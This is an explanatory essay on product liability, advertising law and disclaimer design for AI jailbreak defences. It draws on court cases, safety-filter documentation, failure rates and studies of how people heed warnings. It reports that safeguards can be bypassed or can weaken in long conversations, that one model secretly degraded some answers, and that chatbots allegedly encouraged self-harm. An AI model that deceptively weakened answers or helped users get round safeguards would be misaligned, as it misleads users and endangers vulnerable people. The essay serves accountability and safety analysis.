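Companies have a legal defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that knew of a jailbreak could not use this defence, even if no fix existed, but it could still argue that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

A developer also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was a missing safety update within its control. This puts pressure on developers to fix known jailbreaks promptly in models that run on their own servers.

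Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly to blame, but the company's liability to that person stays the same if someone else was partly to blame. Suppose a defect in a chatbot's safeguards lets a user get help with an attack, and the user injures a neighbour. If the neighbour can prove that the defect was a cause of the injury, the user's fault does not reduce the compensation the company owes. If the user is injured instead, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because the user was partly to blame.

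Member states must also ensure that no contract limits or excludes this liability towards the injured person, so a clause in which users accept all risk of harmful answers would not defeat a claim under the directive. Developers and deployers can still agree between themselves who pays, but if both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

Proving a defect in a language model could be very hard for an individual. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company may try to rebut either presumption, which is easier for a developer that has kept records of its tests, including the failures.

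### Safety claims in American advertising

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it restricts what companies may claim. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it. This applies to implied claims in advertisements as well as explicit ones. The evidence required depends on the product, the type of claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

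A company that advertises that its filter "blocks all harmful content" is claiming a failure rate of zero. No test can support that claim, because even a test with no failures can't rule out a small failure rate. The company could accurately report, for example, that the filter blocked all 3,000 harmful requests in a named test. But if the test included no determined attackers, the company would still mislead buyers by implying that the result applied to them.

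Developers who advertise a percentage need evidence for it too. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the company had trained the model only for academic writing. A company that sells a filter runs the same risk if it tests the filter on plain requests and then advertises the result as the filter's performance against jailbreaks.

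In 2024 the FTC also accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about how well its AI-powered security scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. According to the FTC, the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the accusations, but the settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

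A disclaimer in small print does not correct a false headline, because the FTC considers the overall impression on a reasonable customer. A deployer that advertises its product as "safe for children" is making its own claim, so the supplier's assurance is not enough. The deployer needs to see the supplier's evidence and check that it applies to children using that product.

State attorneys general now make similar arguments against OpenAI, and eight of them sued on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and some complaints also allege that users can easily get round the guardrails. The states still have to prove these allegations.

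### What courts and tribunals have ruled

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held a deployer responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not in fact give the reduction after travel, and another page of its website had the correct policy.

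Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

Other courts do not have to follow the decision, and the case involved neither a jailbreak nor physical harm. Its reasoning is still a problem for a company that deploys a chatbot to answer customers' questions and then relies on a notice telling them to check the answers elsewhere.

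In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that a companion chatbot on Character.AI had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

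That ruling allowed Garcia to pursue her claims but did not find that the app was defective. In January 2026 the defendants, who included Google, agreed to settle, so no jury decided which safeguards the company should have had. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

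Two rulings against OpenAI in April 2026 were narrower still. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide continue alongside a state case over his killing of his mother. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

In the other case, a woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, until the next hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not find OpenAI liable, but it shows that a court may treat an account ban as a safeguard the company must maintain once it knows of a specific danger.

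### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the terms of use

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the complaint claims OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the family can prove this, it would support an argument that OpenAI left out a reasonable safeguard, because the company would have had a working version of it.

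OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 reply, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The referrals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but the allegation concerns the replies in which the safeguards failed.

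OpenAI also argued that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid users to seek self-harm advice or bypass safeguards. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's claim that the harm resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

The most important of those descriptions is "unforeseeable". California's standard jury instruction on product misuse requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. A company that writes a rule against a certain use has evidently foreseen that use. *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (News, 2025) also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Users can have long conversations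 without trying to bypass a safeguard.

The argument has some force, because people who deliberately defeat a safeguard bear some responsibility for the result. California juries can reduce damages to reflect the user's share of the fault. An adult who spends days breaking a filter to obtain weapon instructions, and is then injured by the weapon, has a weak claim against the developer.

A developer's argument that the user broke its terms by getting round a filter is much weaker when the user is a child or in crisis. A filter against weapon instructions protects the public from the user, but a filter against self-harm is there to protect the person getting round it, whose persistence may be a sign that they are in danger. Minors in California can also generally cancel contracts they have made. The terms do not bind people who never agreed to them, so OpenAI could not use them against the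 estate of Soelberg's mother.

Press coverage up to November 2026 shows no court accepting or rejecting the argument in this case. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them.

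### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

No single law sets out who should do what about a defence that sometimes fails. A fair way to divide the tasks is to give each one to whoever has the information and power to do it.

| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Measured failure rates, how it tested, and known weak conditions | What the product is for, who may use it and which safeguards are on |
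| Test | The model and its safeguards, before release and after each change | The complete product, with its own instructions, languages and users |
| Monitor | Patterns of misuse across customers | Its own users' conversations and complaints |
| Repair | Retrain the model or adjust the safeguards, and tell deployers | Restrict or switch off the affected feature until a repair arrives |

A failure rate is of little use to a deployer unless the developer also discloses which requests and attacks it used in the test, whether the attackers adapted to the defence, how often the grader was wrong, and how many harmless requests the defence refused at the same settings. The developer should also name the conditions that weaken its safeguards, such as long conversations, certain languages or a contract without data retention. It can do this without publishing the wording of a jailbreak, and it can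 share the details in confidence with a deployer that needs them to protect its users.

A deployer has to run its own tests because it adds standing instructions, documents and tools to the model the developer tested, and its users may ask about subjects that the developer's test barely covered. For evidence that its student chatbot mishandles fewer than 1% of messages from people in crisis, a university would need to test about 300 realistic and varied messages with no failures. If even one fails, it needs a larger test or a better safeguard. The university should also test long conversations, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in them, and a test of single messages would miss this.

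Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on the results. The deployer needs staff who can take over a conversation, suspend an account or switch off the chatbot, and a contact at the developer who will respond. After a repair, the deployer should repeat the failed tests and check that the repair has not blocked ordinary users.

It is less clear when a company must alert someone outside the conversation. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations but told neither his parents nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn of credible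 threats.

OpenAI's point is reasonable, because a therapist knows the patient and hears far fewer conversations. Automatic alerts would also produce false positives, and a mistaken call to the police could cause serious harm. But a company can have a trained person review the most serious flags without taking on all the duties of a therapist.

### What a company may leave to the user

A company may expect adults to check an answer before acting on it if they have the time and knowledge to do so and the company has been honest about the chatbot's limits. It may also expect them not to use the product to hurt people. But it should not expect ordinary users to detect failures they cannot see, such as a filter that is off or safeguards that have weakened after two hours of conversation.

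Companies should rely much less on children than on adults to protect themselves. If children are likely to use a product, the company has to plan for them to ignore warnings, test the limits and lie about their age. A minimum age in the terms of use does little unless the company takes reasonable steps to enforce it. Parents can choose settings and talk to their children about the product, but they can't supervise every conversation and usually can't see the developer's test results.

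A person in crisis may be unable to weigh a disclaimer, so safeguards for such users have to work on plain requests, without relying on the user to notice a problem or ask for help in the right words. Oregon's lawsuit of November 2026 cites a test in which ChatGPT for Teens received more than 200 messages that called for a crisis response. It offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in 25% of cases, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The state has yet to prove its case, and the test prompts were not a sample of real conversations. But if the figure is roughly right, OpenAI should improve the safeguard before it considers how to word a warning.

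## What a disclaimer should say, and whether readers act on it

Some harmful answers will get through even after a company has improved its safeguards as far as it reasonably can. A disclaimer should tell the people who rely on those safeguards how often this happens, when it is most likely and what to do about it. A notice that "no AI system is perfect" is too vague, because it is equally true of a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests and one that misses half.

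### What providers tell their customers

Deployers can buy or download ready-made filters, and the documentation may be their only evidence of how well a filter works. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a safety classifier that deployers can run on their own computers. The November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* covers Azure AI Content Safety, a filter for text and images. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* is part of the user guide to the filters that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free moderation service to businesses that build products on its models. The table compares these four documents with the paper in which Kramár and colleagues at Google proposed their probes.

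| Source | Failure rate | Known weak conditions | Further safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 31% of harmful English answers missed | Topics that need current facts, large numbers of images, deliberate attacks | A separate detector of prompt attacks |
| Microsoft | None | Untested languages, edited images, words that depend on context | Human review |
| AWS | None in the user guide | User text without the right tags | Input checks, security tests |
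| OpenAI | None | None specific to the moderation service | Human review, adversarial tests, user log-ins |
| Kramár and colleagues | 9% of plain attack requests missed, 42% of disguised ones | Attackers who adapt, harm that appears only in the answer | A language-model classifier for uncertain cases |

On Meta's own test answers, its classifier missed 31% of harmful answers in English and 57% in seven other languages. It missed 59% when the request included one image and 39% when it included several. It wrongly flagged 11% of harmless answers in English and 3% in the other languages. A deployer can use these rates to estimate how many harmful answers will reach users. If a chatbot's model gives 100 harmful English answers a month, and they resemble the ones in Meta's test, the classifier will let about 31 through.

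Meta's figures are averages over 13 kinds of harm, so a deployer worried mainly about self-harm can't tell how well the filter handles it. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark of such filters, reports that performance varies widely between kinds of risk and that most filters remain vulnerable to deliberate attack. Meta acknowledges that Llama Guard is vulnerable too, but doesn't report how often attacks get past it. It refers deployers to a second product, *Prompt Guard*, which comes in two sizes. Meta says the smaller version suits products that handle only English but stops slightly fewer attacks.

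Microsoft warns that its filter "might not be perfectly accurate" and declines to give a general accuracy figure because accuracy depends on each customer's use and data. That is a good reason not to promise every customer the same rate, but Microsoft could still publish the result of a named test, as Meta did.

Microsoft is more specific about weak conditions, listing the eight languages in which its filter works. *Prompt Shields* lists the same eight for the company's jailbreak detector. Microsoft also tells customers to measure both kinds of error on their own data, and suggests starting with 50 examples per category. By the 3/n rule, a filter that caught all 50 harmful examples could still miss about 6% of harmful content, so deployers need to test many more examples before relying on the result.

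AWS makes a stronger claim in its advertising than in its user guide. On its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS says the service helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images, but doesn't identify the test. The claim dates back to at least March 2025, when it appeared in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*. "Up to" makes 88% a best case, so customers can't work out an average miss rate from it.

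AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, part of the user guide, contains a warning that is more useful than the percentage. With two of the commands for sending text to a model, deployers must tag the part that the user wrote. If they leave out the tags, the filter does not check for prompt attacks, however well it performed in testing. Deployers can fix this mistake by changing a few lines of code.

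OpenAI advises developers to keep customers' expectations "calibrated appropriately". It says its moderation service can help reduce the frequency of unsafe content but doesn't say by how much, so developers who want to tell customers how often unsafe content appears have to measure that themselves. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* recommends documenting known weaknesses, because prevention sometimes cannot remove all unintended harm.

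### OpenAI's warning about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a text was and failed to block it.

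A deployer can act on that warning by limiting the length of conversations or having a person review long ones. But OpenAI did not say how many messages count as long or how much the failure rate rises, so the deployer would have to guess where to set the limit.

Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to cause failures, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

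In the announcement, OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. An 80% reduction leaves 20% of the earlier failures, so if 1% of responses had fallen short before the change, 0.2% would fall short afterwards. Heise's *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology news site, misread the estimate and concluded that more than 20% of all responses still fell short.

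OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. These figures don't show how many responses are still unsafe. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. A disclaimer should therefore give the failure rate, and can add the size of any improvement.

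Few people in a long conversation with ChatGPT will have read OpenAI's blog. ChatGPT already suggests a break during very long sessions, and OpenAI could use that message to tell users that the safeguards may be weaker in long conversations. This would help some users, but not everyone in a crisis, so OpenAI still has to strengthen the safeguards.

### Hidden limits on Fable 5

Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed their answer. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards covered requests for help developing advanced language models. The company disclosed in the model's system card, a long technical document, that it would "limit effectiveness" on such requests without notifying the user.

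Anthropic reversed the policy after an outcry. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post of 11 June, quotes the company's apology and explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. It had expected hidden safeguards to let it release the model sooner, with very few false positives, but now called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, users would see when a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers whose software sends requests through the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

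A hidden limit makes a false positive much more harmful. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a student's harmless question about training a small model. If the system refuses openly, the student can rephrase the question, complain or look elsewhere. If it gives a deliberately weakened answer, the student may believe it and waste a week on a bad method. Anthropic would also be less likely to hear about the error, because users cannot report a block they don't know about. The statement in the system card did not solve this, because it could not identify which answers Anthropic had weakened.

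In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that could send individual messages in sensitive conversations to another model. ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). But users are unlikely to ask unless they already suspect a change.

Businesses may get clearer notice. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company returns an error and emails a warning when a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5. It ends access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. AWS lets each deployer write the message that users receive when the filter blocks something. The deployer can use it to explain that a filter, not a technical fault, stopped the request, and how to challenge the decision.

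### Whether people act on warnings

Most experiments on AI warnings are about wrong answers to factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreak disclaimers. They are most relevant to people who get a bad answer without trying to, because someone who jailbreaks a model wants the answer and has little reason to heed a warning about it.

Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson compared a disclaimer with two other ways of discouraging blind trust in a randomised experiment with 400 people, published in 2024. Participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in images, then received advice from a language model and answered again. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the model. A warning that makes people distrust good and bad answers alike may prevent some mistakes, but it also makes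 the product less useful.

Information that helps people check an answer may work better. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without explanations and sources. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. The experiment did not test disclaimers, but its results suggest that a disclaimer should warn readers about possible problems and give them a way to check for them.

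People may act on a model's answer even when they doubt it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which 77 people took quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a language model that researchers had set up to give plausible false information. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs, and sometimes accepted false information even after hesitating. The researchers observed these habits but did not test a remedy.

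In a 2021 study with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting a computer's advice, for example by deciding on their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company's most effective precaution may therefore be the one its customers like least.

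Studies of other kinds of warning show that design can matter a great deal. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to real browser users. People ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For insecure connections, they ignored a third of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's. The two browsers also had different users and settings, so design may explain only part of the gap. These warnings also interrupted people before they reached a site, unlike a line of small print under a chat window.

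People also pay less attention to a warning they see often, an effect called habituation. In a 2018 study, Anthony Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and received warnings about the apps' access to their data. The participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

This makes it hard to decide how often a chatbot should display a disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) searched models' answers to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images for phrases warning that the model was not a substitute for a doctor. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

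The researchers recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the severity of the case. They found that models had almost stopped giving warnings, but their results don't show whether this harmed patients or whether patients had heeded the earlier warnings. The evidence on habituation gives reason to doubt that repeating the same sentence in every answer would help for long. Adapting the warning to the case is more promising, because someone who describes chest pain would then see a different warning than someone who asks about vitamins.

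A company can test its own wording by giving some volunteers a vague notice and others a specific one, then comparing how many in each group report a staged bad answer. If 10% report it with the vague notice, the company would need about 700 volunteers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15% with the specific one. It should also repeat the test after several weeks of use, because the notice may become less effective over time.

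### What to put in a disclaimer

Readers need to know which subjects, languages and types of content the defence checks. Anthropic's published list for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers also names related activities they do not cover, such as cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. AWS's guardrails do not work with image-generation models, so a customer who assumed they did would have no protection for generated images.

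The disclaimer should give the defence's miss rate and false-positive rate, both measured at the same settings. It should also give the size and date of the test, and whether it included jailbreaks. If the rates differ greatly between kinds of harm, the provider should list them separately.

A disclaimer should describe each condition in which the defence is weaker, specifically enough for readers to recognise it. "Unusual inputs" is too vague. If the provider has not tested a common condition, the disclaimer should say so.

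The disclaimer should state which other safeguards the customer needs and who supplies each one. A developer may assume that the deployer checks users' identities, while the deployer assumes that the developer monitors for misuse. If nobody does either job, the joint failure rate may be much higher than both expect.

OpenAI advises developers to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor the reports. The disclaimer should tell users where to report a harmful answer, what to include and how soon they will get a reply. It should also tell users in danger whom to contact immediately.

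AWS periodically updates the models behind its Bedrock Guardrails filters without any action by the customer, and recommends that customers keep testing, according to its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. A failure rate measured before an update may no longer be accurate afterwards. The provider should therefore state in the disclaimer which version it tested, revise the disclaimer after each significant change, and set a date to review it even if nothing significant has changed.

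### A specimen for a business

A company that sells a filter might write this vague disclaimer:

> Our industry-leading filter helps keep your customers safe. No AI system is perfect, and results may vary. Customers are responsible for their own use of the product.

The following version is more useful. The product, dates and figures are all invented.

> Harbour Filter 3.2 checks text in English and Spanish for help with weapons, illegal drugs and self-harm. It does not check images, attached files or other subjects. In our October 2026 tests, it missed 18 of 1,500 plainly worded harmful requests in English (1.2%) and 20 of 500 in Spanish (4%). It also missed 260 of 2,000 English jailbreak attempts we had prepared in advance (13%), and two experts who could adapt their attacks got past it within five hours. It blocked 90 of 10,000 harmless customer messages (0.9%). The filter is less reliable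 in conversations of more than 50 messages, and we have not tested it beyond 100. It checks only text that your software marks as coming from a user. You need to supply a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and staff to review flagged conversations. We look for attacks across customers, unless your contract prevents us from keeping data. If a harmful answer gets through, we ask you to save the conversation, suspend the affected feature if people are at risk, and call our emergency line. A member of staff will respond within four hours. We will revise this statement after every update, and by April 2027 at the latest.

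A deployer can use the specific version to estimate the filter's errors on its own service. Suppose an English-language chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts like those in the test. The filter would miss about 11 of the 900 plain requests and 13 of the jailbreak attempts, or 24 in total. The model might refuse some of those 24. If the chatbot also receives 200,000 harmless messages, the filter would block about 1,800 of them.

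The deployer can then decide whether it has enough staff to handle those cases. It also knows that it should not launch a Spanish service based on the English results, and that the jailbreak figure does not apply to experts who keep trying.

### A specimen for a chatbot user

Many chatbots have a notice like this:

> AI can make mistakes. Please use responsibly.

A more useful notice would be short and would concentrate on what the user can do. These figures are also invented.

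> This chatbot can give harmful answers, even if you do not ask for them. In our October 2026 test, it gave harmful answers to 3 out of every 200 harmful requests. The risk is higher in long conversations. If an answer encourages you to hurt yourself or anyone else, do not follow it. Contact your local emergency service or crisis line, then press "Report" so our staff can check the answer. We will tell you whenever we block a message or switch you to a different model. We will review this notice by April 2027.

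The failure rate matters less in a disclaimer for users than in the business version, because most users never make a harmful request and so cannot work out their own risk from the rate. Including it does stop the company from describing a common failure as "rare", and the company can link to the full test results for readers who want them.

To limit habituation, the company could show the whole notice when someone first uses the chatbot, and repeat the sentence about long conversations only when a conversation gets long. If someone appears to be in crisis, the chatbot should give the crisis number immediately and leave out the statistics. The company should also replace "your local emergency service or crisis line" with the names and numbers of real services in each country where it operates.

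### The risk of helping attackers

Publishing a weakness can save attackers time. If a company reveals which of 20 languages its filter handles poorly, an attacker no longer has to try all 20. Anthropic's first reason for hiding some of Fable 5's limits was that an attacker who knows which requests a safeguard has blocked can refine the next attempt.

More detailed disclosures help attackers more. An attacker who reads that a defence has a 13% miss rate learns that some attempts will work, but not which ones. Knowing a general condition for failure, such as "long conversations", helps a little more, and the wording of a working jailbreak gives the attacker almost everything they need. Companies can publish the miss rate and the general condition, but share the wording only in confidence.

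Anthropic points out that security specialists and the US government generally favour responsible disclosure of software flaws because it helps defenders more than attackers. This reasoning best supports disclosing weaknesses in jailbreak defences when customers can act on the information. For example, AWS customers who don't know they must tag user text may have no protection against jailbreaks, while attackers gain little from knowing about the requirement.

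The comparison is weaker when nobody has a fix. A software company can usually issue a patch before it publishes the details, but OpenAI could not remove the weakness in long conversations with one update. Before publishing the details, a developer without a fix can limit the affected feature, or tell deployers in confidence and set a date for telling the public. Keeping the weakness secret indefinitely would leave deployers unable to protect their users, while attackers could still find it by experimenting.

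Notices about blocked messages can also be brief. A user needs to know that a filter blocked the message and how to appeal, but not the message's score or how close it was to the threshold.

### The risk of shifting the blame

Some disclaimers try to move responsibility to the customer. The licence for Meta's classifier provides it "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. AWS's *Prompt injection security* says that customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, such as a name typed into a form.

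As AWS says, the customer controls much of the application, including the tags and the tools the model can use. But programmers can prevent most SQL injection with a standard method that separates commands from data. Language models process instructions and other text together, and no equally reliable method exists for separating them. An attack may succeed even if the customer follows all of AWS's advice, so it would be unfair to blame the customer for every successful attack.

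A disclaimer should therefore ask readers to do only what they can do. A deployer can tag text, for example, but cannot retrain AWS's filter or check other customers' systems for the same attack, so AWS should state what it will do about both.

A clause that shifts blame may have no legal effect, as under the EU's rules on defective products, but a specific disclaimer can make a provider easier to hold to account. If Harbour Filter's customers measure a miss rate of 8% on plain English requests like those in the company's test, they can compare it with the published 1.2% and demand an explanation. They could not make that comparison if the company had said only that "results may vary".
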